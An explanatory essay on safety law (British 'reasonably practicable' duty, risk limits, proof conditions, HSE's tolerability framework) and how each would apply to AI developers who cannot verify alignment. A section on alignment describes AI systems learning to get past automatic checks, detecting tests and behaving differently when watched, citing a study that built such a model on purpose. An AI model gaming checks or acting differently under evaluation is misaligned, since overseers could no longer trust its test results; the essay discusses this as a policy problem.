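# Duties to reduce risk and limits on acceptable risk in safety law, and how each would apply to AI developers who cannot verify alignment

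## Two ways the law can restrain a dangerous activity

Safety law governs work, products and installations that can injure or kill people, from factories and mines to medicines, pesticides, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Little of it bans dangerous activities outright, because most useful activities carry some risk. Legislators and regulators instead decide how much risk an operator may impose on workers, customers and neighbours, and they have two main ways of doing so. They can order the operator to reduce the risk as far as some standard of effort requires, and let the activity continue with whatever risk remains. Or they can set a maximum level of risk, or require the operator to show some fact about safety beforehand, and stop the activity if the operator doesn't meet the requirement.

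In much of ordinary industry, it hardly matters whether the law imposes a duty to reduce risk or a limit on acceptable risk, because an operator who takes the usual precautions satisfies both. The choice matters when the best known precautions still leave a serious danger, or when nobody can tell how much danger they leave. Developers of advanced AI may be in that position, because they can train a system that behaves well in tests without being able to confirm that it will behave well elsewhere.

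### The terms

A reduction duty is a legal duty to lower risk as far as some standard of effort requires, with no fixed level that the operator must reach. For example, a rule that motorists must drive as carefully as the weather allows requires them to slow down in thick fog, but lets them carry on once they have. British law mostly requires what is "reasonably practicable", which lets an employer leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Several American statutes require what is "feasible". *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) explains that this means reducing the risk as far as the activity can bear and still flourish in the long run. By definition, such a duty cannot require the activity to close down.

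A risk limit is a level of risk above which an activity may not go on, however much the operator has done to reduce it. The alcohol limit for drivers works this way, using blood alcohol as a proxy for the risk of a crash. Someone over the limit may not drive, however carefully. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Other limits are expressed in words, such as the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, one of Keating's examples, which allows pesticide residue on food only where there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure. Regulators applying this standard do not consider what it costs farmers to meet it.

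A proof condition is a rule that an activity may not start until someone has shown a specified fact about its safety. For example, a learner may not drive alone before passing the driving test. A proof condition resembles a risk limit, but missing evidence is enough to trigger it, so even a learner who already drives well must pass the test first.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has taken the required measures, such as the chance of dying in a crash while wearing a seat belt. A duty to reduce risk always accepts some residual risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), writes that risk from an activity "can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity is stopped". The statement comes from *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide written mainly for new HSE staff (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable").

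The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can establish the level of risk. For example, if a car-hire contract requires the customer to prove that a scratch was there before the hire, the customer pays when there is no evidence either way.

### The difference in numbers

Suppose that each worker at a plant has a 1-in-500 chance of being killed by the work in any one year. That is more than two hundred times the risk for a worker in Great Britain, which HSE puts at less than 1 in 100,000 a year. If the plant employs 4,000 people, eight of them will die in an average year. The employer buys and installs the best available safety measure, which lowers the risk to 1 in 800, or five deaths a year.

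The measure saves three lives a year and no better one exists, so the employer has complied with a reduction duty. Work continues, with five expected deaths a year as the residual risk. Suppose instead that the law sets a limit of 1 in 1,000, which means four deaths a year for this workforce. The employer has done everything possible but is still over the limit, so work stops until somebody invents a better measure.

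A reduction duty can be stricter than a limit. Suppose the available measure were much better and brought the risk down to 1 in 2,000, and a second, cheap measure would halve the risk again. An employer who faces only the limit can ignore the second measure, because the risk is already well below 1 in 1,000. An employer under a reduction duty has to install it, and one more worker a year survives. Keating says that the American "safe level" standard is normally stricter than feasible reduction. That is because a "safe level" in his sense leaves no significant risk. A limit of 1 in 1,000 leaves a good deal of it, and below that limit only a reduction duty gives the employer a legal reason to do more.

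The figures so far have been certain, but real ones seldom are. Suppose the plant's engineers can only estimate that the risk after the first measure is between 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,200. This is a fairly small problem for a reduction duty, because the employer only needs to know roughly how much the measure reduces the risk to compare that with its cost. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the uncertainty is decisive, because the true risk could be above or below the limit. On the same evidence, the plant stays open if an inspector has to prove that the risk is too high, but closes if the employer has to prove that it is low enough. A risk limit with the burden of proof on the operator therefore works much like a proof condition.

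Sometimes there is not even a range, because people can identify a hazard but cannot quantify its risk. In *Known Unknowns*, the law professor Lytton uses the title phrase for such hazards. He argues that when one causes harm, public pressure often leads Congress to order an agency to set a specific, science-based threshold. Without the science to base one on, the agency must either delay the rule or fabricate a justification for a number.

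### Laws that combine the structures

Real laws often combine a reduction duty, a risk limit and a proof condition. Britain's *Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017*, which protect people from radiation at work, contain all three. Under regulation 7, a firm that uses radiation to check welds for cracks (industrial radiography) must apply for and receive the regulator's consent before it begins. Regulation 8 forbids the work unless the firm has made an assessment "sufficient to demonstrate" that it has identified every hazard that could cause a radiation accident and evaluated the size of the risks. Both are proof conditions, but regulation 8 requires the firm to prove only that it understands the danger, not that the danger is small.

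Once work begins, regulation 9 imposes a reduction duty: the firm must restrict everyone's exposure "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulation 12 adds a limit on dose, which is a proxy for risk, as blood alcohol is. *Schedule 3 Dose limits* sets the limit for an adult worker at 20 millisieverts in a calendar year. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of the harm to the body. If a radiographer has received 16 millisieverts, she is under the limit, but the firm's duty to reduce her exposure continues. The firm must also investigate whether it is doing enough, because she has passed 15. If she reaches 21, the firm has broken the limit, however good its precautions were.

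Four features decide how much a law of this kind restrains in practice, and the radiation rules illustrate each of them.

One difference is that the duty in regulation 9 takes cost into account, while the general limit in regulation 12 does not. Lawyers and economists have disagreed for decades about whether cost should count. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis hold that spending on safety should stop where a further dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm, and that a rule demanding more is irrational. Keating replies that this calculation treats many people as though they were one, when the activity profits some and injures others, and a saving to the operator does nothing for a worker who dies. Cost can also influence where a limit is set. Koessler and colleagues list the cost of precautions among the trade-offs that anyone choosing an acceptable level of risk has to face.

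Who sets the standard also matters. A government minister set the dose limits, on proposals from HSE and the nuclear regulator, and no employer can change them. Under regulation 9, the employer first judges what is reasonably practicable, and an inspector may later disagree. For AI, Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with their own risk limits but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define them. They also warn that a limit gives a company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of its risk. That incentive exists whoever sets the limit.

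The radiation rules put the burden of proof largely on the employer, who must provide the demonstration that regulation 8 requires. Under the British reduction duty, too, an employer must be able to justify leaving out a measure.

Exceptions to a limit can be wide or narrow. The regulations do not apply their dose limits to patients undergoing medical exposures, since a person with cancer may need a dose that would be unlawful for the radiographer. The exception for workers is narrower. An employer who can "demonstrate to the appropriate authority" that the yearly limit is impracticable for a particular employee, given the nature of the work, may receive permission to use a different one. Paragraph 8 of the schedule sets this limit at 100 millisieverts over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. The average is still 20 a year, so the employer can spread the dose unevenly without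 raising the five-year total.

### Alignment, and being unable to verify it

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment more broadly in its glossary, as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole. The narrower meaning is enough to show the legal difficulty.

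A system can lack the property even if nobody has made an obvious mistake. Developers train a system by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well on the tasks they give it, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Several different aims may fit the same training. For example, a system trained to write programs that pass automatic checks may have learned to write correct programs, or to get past checks. Both aims lead to the same behaviour while the checks are good, but to different behaviour when the system can cheat a check. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the general problem goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data and carries it over wrongly to new situations.

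Verifying alignment means producing evidence strong enough to justify relying on it, which takes more than good behaviour in tests. *How we measure alignment*, by the AI company OpenAI, describes the aim as knowing how far one can trust a model in every situation it might encounter. Developers can test only a sample of those situations and hope that the results generalise, which is part of why tests fall short. Engineers cannot test bridges and engines under every condition either, but they use physical theory to predict what happens between the points they tested.

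The other problem, which does not arise with a bridge, is that an AI system may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the behaviours that already hamper safety testing in practice.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out the logic formally. Each hypothesis about a system's aims assigns probabilities to the possible results of a set of tests. The tests can verify a hypothesis only if no rival hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to all of them. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test will, if its detection is reliable, produce the same perfect record as an aligned system. A perfect record therefore shows only that the system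 belongs to a group that includes both kinds, and more tests of the same sort do not narrow the group.

The result assumes that the system can detect the tests and is flexible enough to act on what it detects, and that the evaluators see only its outward behaviour. To show that such a system can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply perfectly when explicit signals indicated that an evaluation was under way. The model behaved differently when the same purpose was only implied. Because he built the model deliberately, it is not evidence of how often the problem arises by accident. He accepts that tests can expose failures and bound how a system behaves under the conditions tested, but a developer learns much more from a failed test than from a passed one.

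An AI developer may have taken every measure known to the field, training its system with care, looking hard for bad behaviour, correcting what it found and hiding nothing. Even if the system now passes all its tests, the developer cannot show how it will behave outside them. The employer at the imaginary plant knew that five workers a year would die, but the developer has no comparable figure because, as Koessler and colleagues say, estimates of AI risk remain highly unreliable. The residual risk might be negligible or enormous.

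Has this developer satisfied a duty to reduce risk, so that it may release the system with the remaining risk? Would a risk limit or a proof condition prevent the release, and who would have to prove what?

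## The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable

The main British duty to reduce risk takes its meaning from a court case about a rock fall. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from the side wall and killed him. According to the encyclopedia article *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the wall was very hard fireclay, unsupported by timber or lining. It gave way because of a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery material that does not bind properly to what is next to it.

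Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of roadways in the mine. The legal charity CASCAIDr, in *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), describes this duty as absolute, except that an owner could escape liability by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach. In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what that phrase meant.

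Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may omit the measure only after showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) also quotes the judgment as requiring the owner to make this calculation before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. The Coal Board lost because it had not proved its side of the calculation.

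### The 1974 Act and who has to prove what

Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which still governs most work in Great Britain. Under section 2(1), employers must ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3(1) requires them, with the same qualification, to run their undertakings without exposing anyone else to risks to their health or safety. The operator of a chemical works therefore owes a duty to the families living beside it as well as to its staff. An employer who breaches either section commits a crime.

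In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every element of the offence, but section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This can leave the prosecution with little to prove. In *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a man died on a farm when his dumper truck overturned and buried him in its load. The prosecutor only had to make out a prima facie case that the employer had not achieved the result the Act requires, according to a note on the case in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*. Lord Hope said the Act is directed at material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones.

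The same allocation applies when an injured worker sues under older factory legislation, as the House of Lords held in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* in the 1960s.

The employer therefore bears the burden of proving that nothing more was reasonably practicable, but does not have to prove that the remaining risk is small. An employer who does not know how large that risk is can still win by showing that every further measure was either impossible or grossly disproportionate.

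### Gross disproportion in numbers

The test can be written as a formula. An employer must take a safety measure unless

**cost > deaths averted × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor**

The value of preventing a death is the amount of money that an official analysis assigns to small reductions in risk that together add up to one fewer death. The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to that benefit before the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

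Suppose a ventilation system would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 workers and last 20 years. It would avert 50 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 deaths. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is worth £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system if it cost more than that. With a disproportion factor of 3, the employer has to install it at any price up to £600,000.

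The last two inputs are both debatable. The £2 million is a round figure for illustration. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations, used about £1 million, which would lower the ceiling to £300,000. The £1 million figure is old and HSE has withdrawn the note, so neither £1 million nor £2 million should be taken as the current official value.

HSE has been reluctant to fix the factor. In its published principles for inspectors, HSE writes that it has no algorithm for determining it and that no authoritative case law considers the question. It says only that the disproportion "must always be gross" and that the factor should rise with the risk. The withdrawn note set the factor at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, for low risks close to "broadly acceptable", and at 10 or more at the boundary of what HSE considers unacceptable. Inspectors were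 to use professional judgement in between. With a factor of 10, the employer in the example would have to pay up to £2 million for the ventilation.

The estimate of deaths averted can matter more than the factor. The note warned that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by an order of magnitude or more. If the true risk reduction were a tenth of what the engineers estimated, or ten times as large, the £600,000 ceiling would become £60,000 or £6 million. HSE argues that increasing the factor with risk compensates for some of this imprecision, because it errs on the side of safety where a mistake would kill the most people.

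Under HSE's rules, the cost of a measure includes installation, operation, maintenance, lost productivity and any temporary shutdown needed to fit it, less whatever the employer saves as a result. When weighing the risk, HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

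Neither the employer's ability to pay nor the project's financial viability counts in deciding what is reasonably practicable. In this respect the British duty is stricter than the American duty to do what is feasible, which on Keating's account requires no more than the activity can bear. A British employer may have to take a measure that would ruin the project, provided the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk. The American duty is stricter in another respect, since an industry cannot omit a measure it can afford merely because the cost far exceeds the benefit.

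### Good practice, and hazards that have none

Few employers do this arithmetic. In most cases HSE compares what they are doing with "relevant good practice", meaning standards of control that it has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of risk. A builder who puts up guard rails to the recognised standard does not have to calculate how many falls they prevent. HSE reasons that whoever established the practice has already considered the cost, the technical feasibility and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Employers who follow it do not need to consider these things explicitly, but they are still under the legal duty.

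HSE warns that even a practice followed throughout an industry may fall short of the law, and that it can stop being good enough as technology improves. If a few employers adopt stricter controls, HSE tells its staff not to enforce those controls until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice. Those employers may also relax their controls, as long as they still meet the standard the law requires.

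When a new technology has no established good practice of its own, HSE's method is for the employer to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, and then consider whether anything more would reduce the risk. HSE presumes that the employer will take any such further measure unless a comparison from "first principles" shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Common sense is often enough for this comparison, but HSE may want a formal cost-benefit analysis for a new technology with potentially serious consequences.

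Such an analysis needs numbers that may not exist for a new technology. Under the withdrawn note, employers were to implement measures that looked reasonable at first sight when uncertainty was large or the worst case could kill many people. HSE would invoke the precautionary principle if two conditions were both met: there was good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood was remote, and the science was too uncertain to rule out a measure on cost. A "plausible causal hypothesis" could count as good reason, even without any record of accidents.

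This rule is fairly demanding about measures that somebody has thought of, and not knowing the size of a risk strengthens the case for taking them. But the duty ends when nobody can identify a further measure. The same note told inspectors that if neither they nor the operator could identify further measures of this kind, the risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

The House of Lords had already considered an undetectable hazard in *Marshall v Gotham Co Ltd* (1954). A mine roof fell and killed a worker because of "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that no known test could reveal before a fall. The claimant argued that the company could have propped all its roofs, but the Lords held that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Reid noted that the danger was very rare and that propping would have taken considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. Propping would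 not have given anything like complete protection, and might have given the miners a false sense of security.

The mine company's position resembles that of an AI developer who has no test that would reveal a misaligned system. But Lord Reid could count the rarity of the danger in the company's favour. AI has no comparable history, so nobody can say that its dangers are rare.

### The European Commission's challenge

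The European Commission thought the British duty was too weak. A 1989 European directive on safety at work, usually called the Framework Directive, requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". During the negotiations, the British and Irish delegations asked to add "so far as is reasonably practicable", but the directive does not include those words. Britain kept them in its own law, and in 2005 the Commission took Britain to court.

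The Commission complained that the phrase let an employer "escape his responsibility" by proving that the necessary measures would have been grossly disproportionate. It argued that employers should remain responsible for any harm to workers' health and safety, except where it resulted from events that were unforeseeable and outside their control, or that no amount of care could have prevented. It also relied on the directive's preamble, which states that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations".

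The British government replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one. It said that British employers were automatically guilty unless they could establish a narrow defence, and that courts applying that defence ignored the employer's finances. It also cited Britain's low rate of workplace deaths, which HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) gives as 1.1 per 100,000 workers in Great Britain in 2003, against a European average of 2.5. That is some evidence that the British system as a whole worked well, but it doesn't show how much the phrase "reasonably practicable" contributed, rather than other factors such as the mix of industries or the quality of inspection.

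The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the directive did not oblige governments to make employers liable without fault. The Commission had also conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk and could decide that some risks were too small to need preventive measures. The Commission had the burden of proof, and the judges found that, after those concessions, it had not explained clearly enough what the duty required apart from liability after an accident.

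The court therefore never held that weighing cost against safety was compatible with the directive. In *The Oracle has spoken*, the Scottish lawyer Stewart (2007) complained of the court's "more than usually Delphic obscurity".

Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court before it ruled, had been much clearer. He agreed that the Commission should lose, because it had argued for liability without fault. But he thought the proper question was whether it was technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk. He considered the British practice of balancing cost against harm incompatible with the directive, even if, as Britain argued, the balance would rarely favour the employer. HSE's news release called his opinion favourable to the UK, which is true of the result he recommended but not of his reasoning.

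McDonald, a barrister, thought the Commission could normally expect to win if it brought another case using the Advocate General's argument. Britain has since left the EU, so the Commission can no longer do this.

The trade union institute ETUI-REHS objected on moral grounds that the British test assumes a life is not worth protecting above a certain price. Supporters of the test could answer that every safety budget is finite, and that the gross disproportion standard still requires employers to spend well beyond the point where costs equal benefits. But the dispute was only about cost. The Advocate General's stricter test would have required employers to pay for every technically feasible measure, but it would not have required them to stop work if a serious risk remained that no available technique could remove.

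### The Supreme Court's doubt about gross disproportion

Four years later the duty was challenged from the opposite side, in a case about noise in the knitting factories of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. Mrs Baker worked in one of them from 1971 to 2001 and lost some of her hearing. Until 1989 her daily exposure was between 85 and 90 decibels. Her employer had complied with an official code of practice from 1972, which recommended a limit of 90.

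She sued under the Factories Act 1961, an older statute that required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal found in her favour. It reasoned that a workplace that damages hearing is unsafe whatever people thought at the time, and that an employer could omit ear protectors only if it showed at least a "substantial disproportion" between their cost and the risk, so her employer should have acted by January 1978.

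In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. The majority held that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depend on the knowledge and standards of the time. An average employer could rely on the official code until the late 1980s and was not liable for exposure below 90 decibels before 1990.

Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, called the idea of substantial disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", meaning a requirement that judges had added to the words Parliament chose. On his reading, the employer only has to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable, and the relevant considerations are largely the same as in the ordinary law of negligence.

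HSE uses the phrase "gross disproportion", which Lord Mance was not discussing. His objection would seem to apply to it even more strongly, since a gross disproportion is presumably larger than a substantial one. If he is right, the factor of 3 in the ventilation example has no basis in the statute. A court might then excuse the employer from taking a measure that cost only a little more than the £200,000 it was worth.

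The remark may not carry much weight. Lord Mance accepted that, given his conclusion about the meaning of "safe", he did not strictly need to decide whether the Court of Appeal's approach to reasonable practicability was right. The remark also concerned the 1961 Act, although the 1974 Act uses the same phrase. HSE has not changed its position, and its guide for new staff, updated in July 2024, still describes the test as gross disproportion and relies on *Edwards*.

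The rest of the ruling may matter more to a firm that knows its product is dangerous. Two of the companies in the case, Pretty Polly and Meridian (part of the Courtaulds group), understood the risk from noise below 90 decibels by the beginning of 1983. According to a table in a Pretty Polly memorandum from December 1982, 10% of workers exposed to 85 decibels for 40 years would suffer hearing damage. The majority held that these companies should have been protecting their workers by the beginning of 1985, five years before the average employer had to. Compliance with an official standard was a good defence, but a much weaker one if the firm had its own evidence that the standard was inadequate.

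The two dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, thought that enough material was available by 1976 for any employer to realise that some workers were at risk, and that ear protectors would have reduced the risk at no great cost.

### Whether stopping counts as a measure

Everyone in these cases assumed that the coal mines and knitting factories would keep operating, and the argument was about props and ear protectors. But the surest way to remove a risk is to give up the activity that causes it. If giving up the activity counts as a "measure", the British duty could sometimes require an operator to stop. Otherwise, the duty governs only how the operator carries on.

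The case that comes closest to an answer concerns Howletts, a zoo in Kent where keepers went into the tigers' enclosures to bond with them. In 1980 a tigress killed two keepers in separate attacks. The Independent reported that a tiger named Balkash later killed another keeper with a bite to the neck. John Aspinall, the owner, suspended the visits and then allowed them again for keepers who had known the tigers from birth. In response, Canterbury City Council used the 1974 Act to ban keepers from the cages.

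The ban lasted about 14 months. An industrial tribunal then upheld Aspinall's appeal by a majority, The Independent reported. The zoo won again in the High Court in *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates* (1996). The court held that the Act does not determine what work people may do and is "properly concerned with the manner of its doing". An activity that is dangerous by ordinary standards may still be legitimate because of the particular task involved. A later tribunal relaxed the condition that at least two keepers be in a cage together, which Aspinall called "unworkable", according to The Independent.

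On this reading, the duty cannot require anyone to refrain from an activity. The wording of section 3 gives this reading some support, since a duty to conduct an undertaking "in such a way" as to avoid exposing people to risk seems to presuppose that the undertaking will go ahead.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the activity. The court treated entering the cage as the work itself. It could have treated looking after tigers as the work and entering the cage as one way of doing it, since many keepers look after tigers from outside the enclosure. The ban would then have concerned only how the work was done. An operator who describes the business narrowly enough can make almost any dangerous method an essential part of it. The decision also does not bind the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court, because it was made by the High Court.

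HSE takes a similar position in its principles for inspectors, with more qualifications. If the "very essence or ethos" of a business depends on a particular design, HSE could not block the undertaking by rejecting that design, and could only ask how to reduce its risks as far as reasonably practicable. HSE says that this depends on the legal context and that such cases will be rare, because there are usually several ways to achieve a business's purpose. Where a safer option exists, HSE may reject the dangerous one or use its powers to prevent further work.

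Those powers include the prohibition notice, which halts an activity. Gowling WLG's *Prohibition notices* explains that inspectors may issue one where an activity involves, or may involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The 1974 Act therefore does stop work, as in the tiger ban. If the employer appeals, however, the barristers' chambers 2 Bedford Row says that HSE has to show there was a risk, and the employer then has to prove that he had done all that was reasonably practicable. An employer who has taken every other available measure can use this to have the notice cancelled, unless stopping the activity is itself a reasonably practicable measure, which was the original question.

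The best counterargument comes from the hierarchy of control, a standard order of preference among safety measures that puts eliminating a hazard above guarding against it. The Framework Directive lists "avoiding risks" as its first principle, followed by evaluating the risks that "cannot be avoided". British regulations contain similar rules. Under the Work at Height Regulations 2005, for example, employers must not have people work at height where it is reasonably practicable to do the work safely in some other way. A window-cleaning firm may therefore have to use long poles from the ground instead of ladders. But this rule only requires the firm to change how it cleans the windows when a safer method will do the same job. It does not cover cases where there is no safer method.

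Section 17 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which most Australian jurisdictions have adopted, requires a business to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and to minimise them only if it cannot reasonably eliminate them. Under section 18, the business must consider how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what the business knows or ought to know about the risk and the ways of dealing with it, and whether those ways are available and suitable. It considers cost last, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

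Ending an activity eliminates its risks, so the words of section 17 could cover it. Neither section states whether ending the activity is one of the available "ways", or whether losing the whole business is a cost to be weighed, so a court could plausibly read them either way.

The authorities do not settle the question. *Howletts* and HSE's principles point towards letting the activity continue, at least where the danger is inseparable from its purpose. But the hierarchy of control is a reason to ask first whether the activity needs to be done that way.

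Whether closure counts as a measure makes a large difference to the imaginary plant in the previous section, where five of 4,000 workers die each year even after the employer has installed the best available measure. Closing the plant would avert those five deaths. At £2 million a death, multiplied by 10, the factor HSE used to apply to risks at the edge of the unacceptable, averting them is worth £100 million a year. If closure counts, the employer must close the plant unless doing so would cost more than that, or £25,000 a year for each worker. Nobody could do this calculation for an activity whose remaining risk is unknown, such as releasing an AI system that may or may not be aligned. If closure does not count, the plant can stay open whatever it earns, unless the regulator has another ground for ruling out a risk of that size.

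## The intolerable region in British regulation

HSE has another ground for stopping an activity, at least in principle. It sorts risks into three regions, and its policy is that an activity in the worst one should not continue, however much it earns.

HSE developed this approach for nuclear power stations and first published it in 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended it to every hazard under the 1974 Act. HSE says on its website that the framework and its principles "have not altered" and that it still relies on them.

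HSE calls the approach the tolerability of risk. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it properly. HSE adds that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone.

### Three regions and three criteria

HSE draws the framework as a triangle, with risk increasing towards the top. The top part is the unacceptable region, and HSE also calls the risks in it intolerable. HSE would rule out an activity in this region "as a matter of principle", whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk to a lower region.

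In the tolerable region, below the intolerable one, the activity may continue if the operator assesses the risk properly, reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable, and keeps checking whether new knowledge or techniques allow further reduction. In the broadly acceptable region at the bottom, HSE regards risks as insignificant and does not usually ask for further action, but the operator still has a legal duty to take any reasonably practicable measure.

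The framework therefore adds a risk limit to the British duty to reduce risk. HSE presents the framework as a combination of three criteria that regulators have used separately, and considers each inadequate alone.

An equity-based criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, it usually sets a limit on the risk that anyone may be made to bear. HSE objects that regulators who apply it often base their decisions on unrealistic worst-case scenarios.

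A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. A regulator can favour safety by requiring the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. HSE objects that this criterion sets no upper limit on risk, because any level of risk passes the test if every further measure costs too much.

Under a technology-based criterion, operators must use state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE points out that furniture makers would then have to keep their workshops as clean as a factory that makes medicines.

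HSE relies mainly on equity-based criteria in the top region and on utility-based criteria in the other two, and it supplements them with technology-based criteria in all three. Keating objects that cost-benefit analysis lets gains to some people make up for deaths among others. The limit at the bottom of the top region partly addresses this objection, because gains to other people no longer count above it.

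### The numbers

HSE sets the boundary of the unacceptable region at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have to bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". It treats a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE compares that figure with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

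The imaginary plant is in the unacceptable region because the risk is 1 in 800 even after the employer has installed the best available measure. If the employer could reduce the risk to just under 1 in 1,000, the risk would become tolerable, even though nearly four workers would still die each year.

These figures describe the risk to one person, so the risk from a disaster that would kill many people at once can fall below them if each person is unlikely to be killed. HSE therefore has a separate figure for major industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

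Suppose 2,000 people live beside a chemical works, and engineers expect an explosion that would kill 50 of them once in 4,000 years. The average resident's risk is 1 in 160,000 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the explosion is more frequent than once in 5,000 years, so HSE would still regard the risk as intolerable.

HSE based this figure on a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk "just tolerable", and HSE took that level as its limit. Because the limit was set at the level of risk already accepted at Canvey Island, it could not have justified closing the installations there. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

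### How firm the limit is

HSE says its limits are guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense", not rigid benchmarks. An activity in the unacceptable region may continue if there are "exceptional reasons", which HSE does not define. Its clearest example of flexibility is the emergency services, who may have to take an otherwise intolerable risk for a short time to save lives. HSE also allows for "fairly exceptional groups" of workers to face a risk above the 1-in-1,000 figure.

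HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite". One reason is that it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even the highest of these risks was about one-thirteenth of the limit. These are industry averages, however, so small groups of workers could have been in much greater danger.

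The other reason is that dangers of this size usually cause public concern, which HSE says often matters far more than the figure in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. Public concern can also lead to action when the figure is low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering their tenants by avoiding the cost of simple safety checks.

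The limits have little direct legal effect. HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and says the document is not guidance on what employers must do. The general duties in the 1974 Act set no maximum risk of death. If HSE considers a risk intolerable, it needs a separate legal means of stopping the activity, such as refusing a licence or persuading ministers to ban it.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) describes how the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) turned HSE's regions into nine numerical targets. Each has a "basic safety level", which marks the edge of the unacceptable region, and a much stricter "basic safety objective", which marks the edge of the broadly acceptable one.

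ONR's policy is that a new facility should at least meet the basic safety levels. If an existing facility fails to meet one, ONR will consider shutting it down, but does not have to. The facility may continue to operate if the operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Two of the basic safety levels are also legal limits on radiation dose, and operators must meet those. For the others, an operator can respond to a breach by showing that it is complying with its duty to reduce risk.

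### What Britain has banned

HSE says it will consider a ban when no available measure would make the risk tolerable. Its main example is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen once used to make dyes. The solid turns directly into vapour, so employers find it very difficult to stop workers from breathing it in. The Carcinogenic Substances Regulations 1967 prohibited its manufacture and its use for any purpose.

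In HSE's account, the risk was so high, and control inherently so difficult, that nobody could find a measure "one could feel confident would work in practice". HSE does not mention the 1-in-1,000 limit or any estimate of how many workers would have died. The ban depended on whether anyone could trust the controls. In this respect it resembles a proof condition, although the authorities already knew the substance was extremely dangerous.

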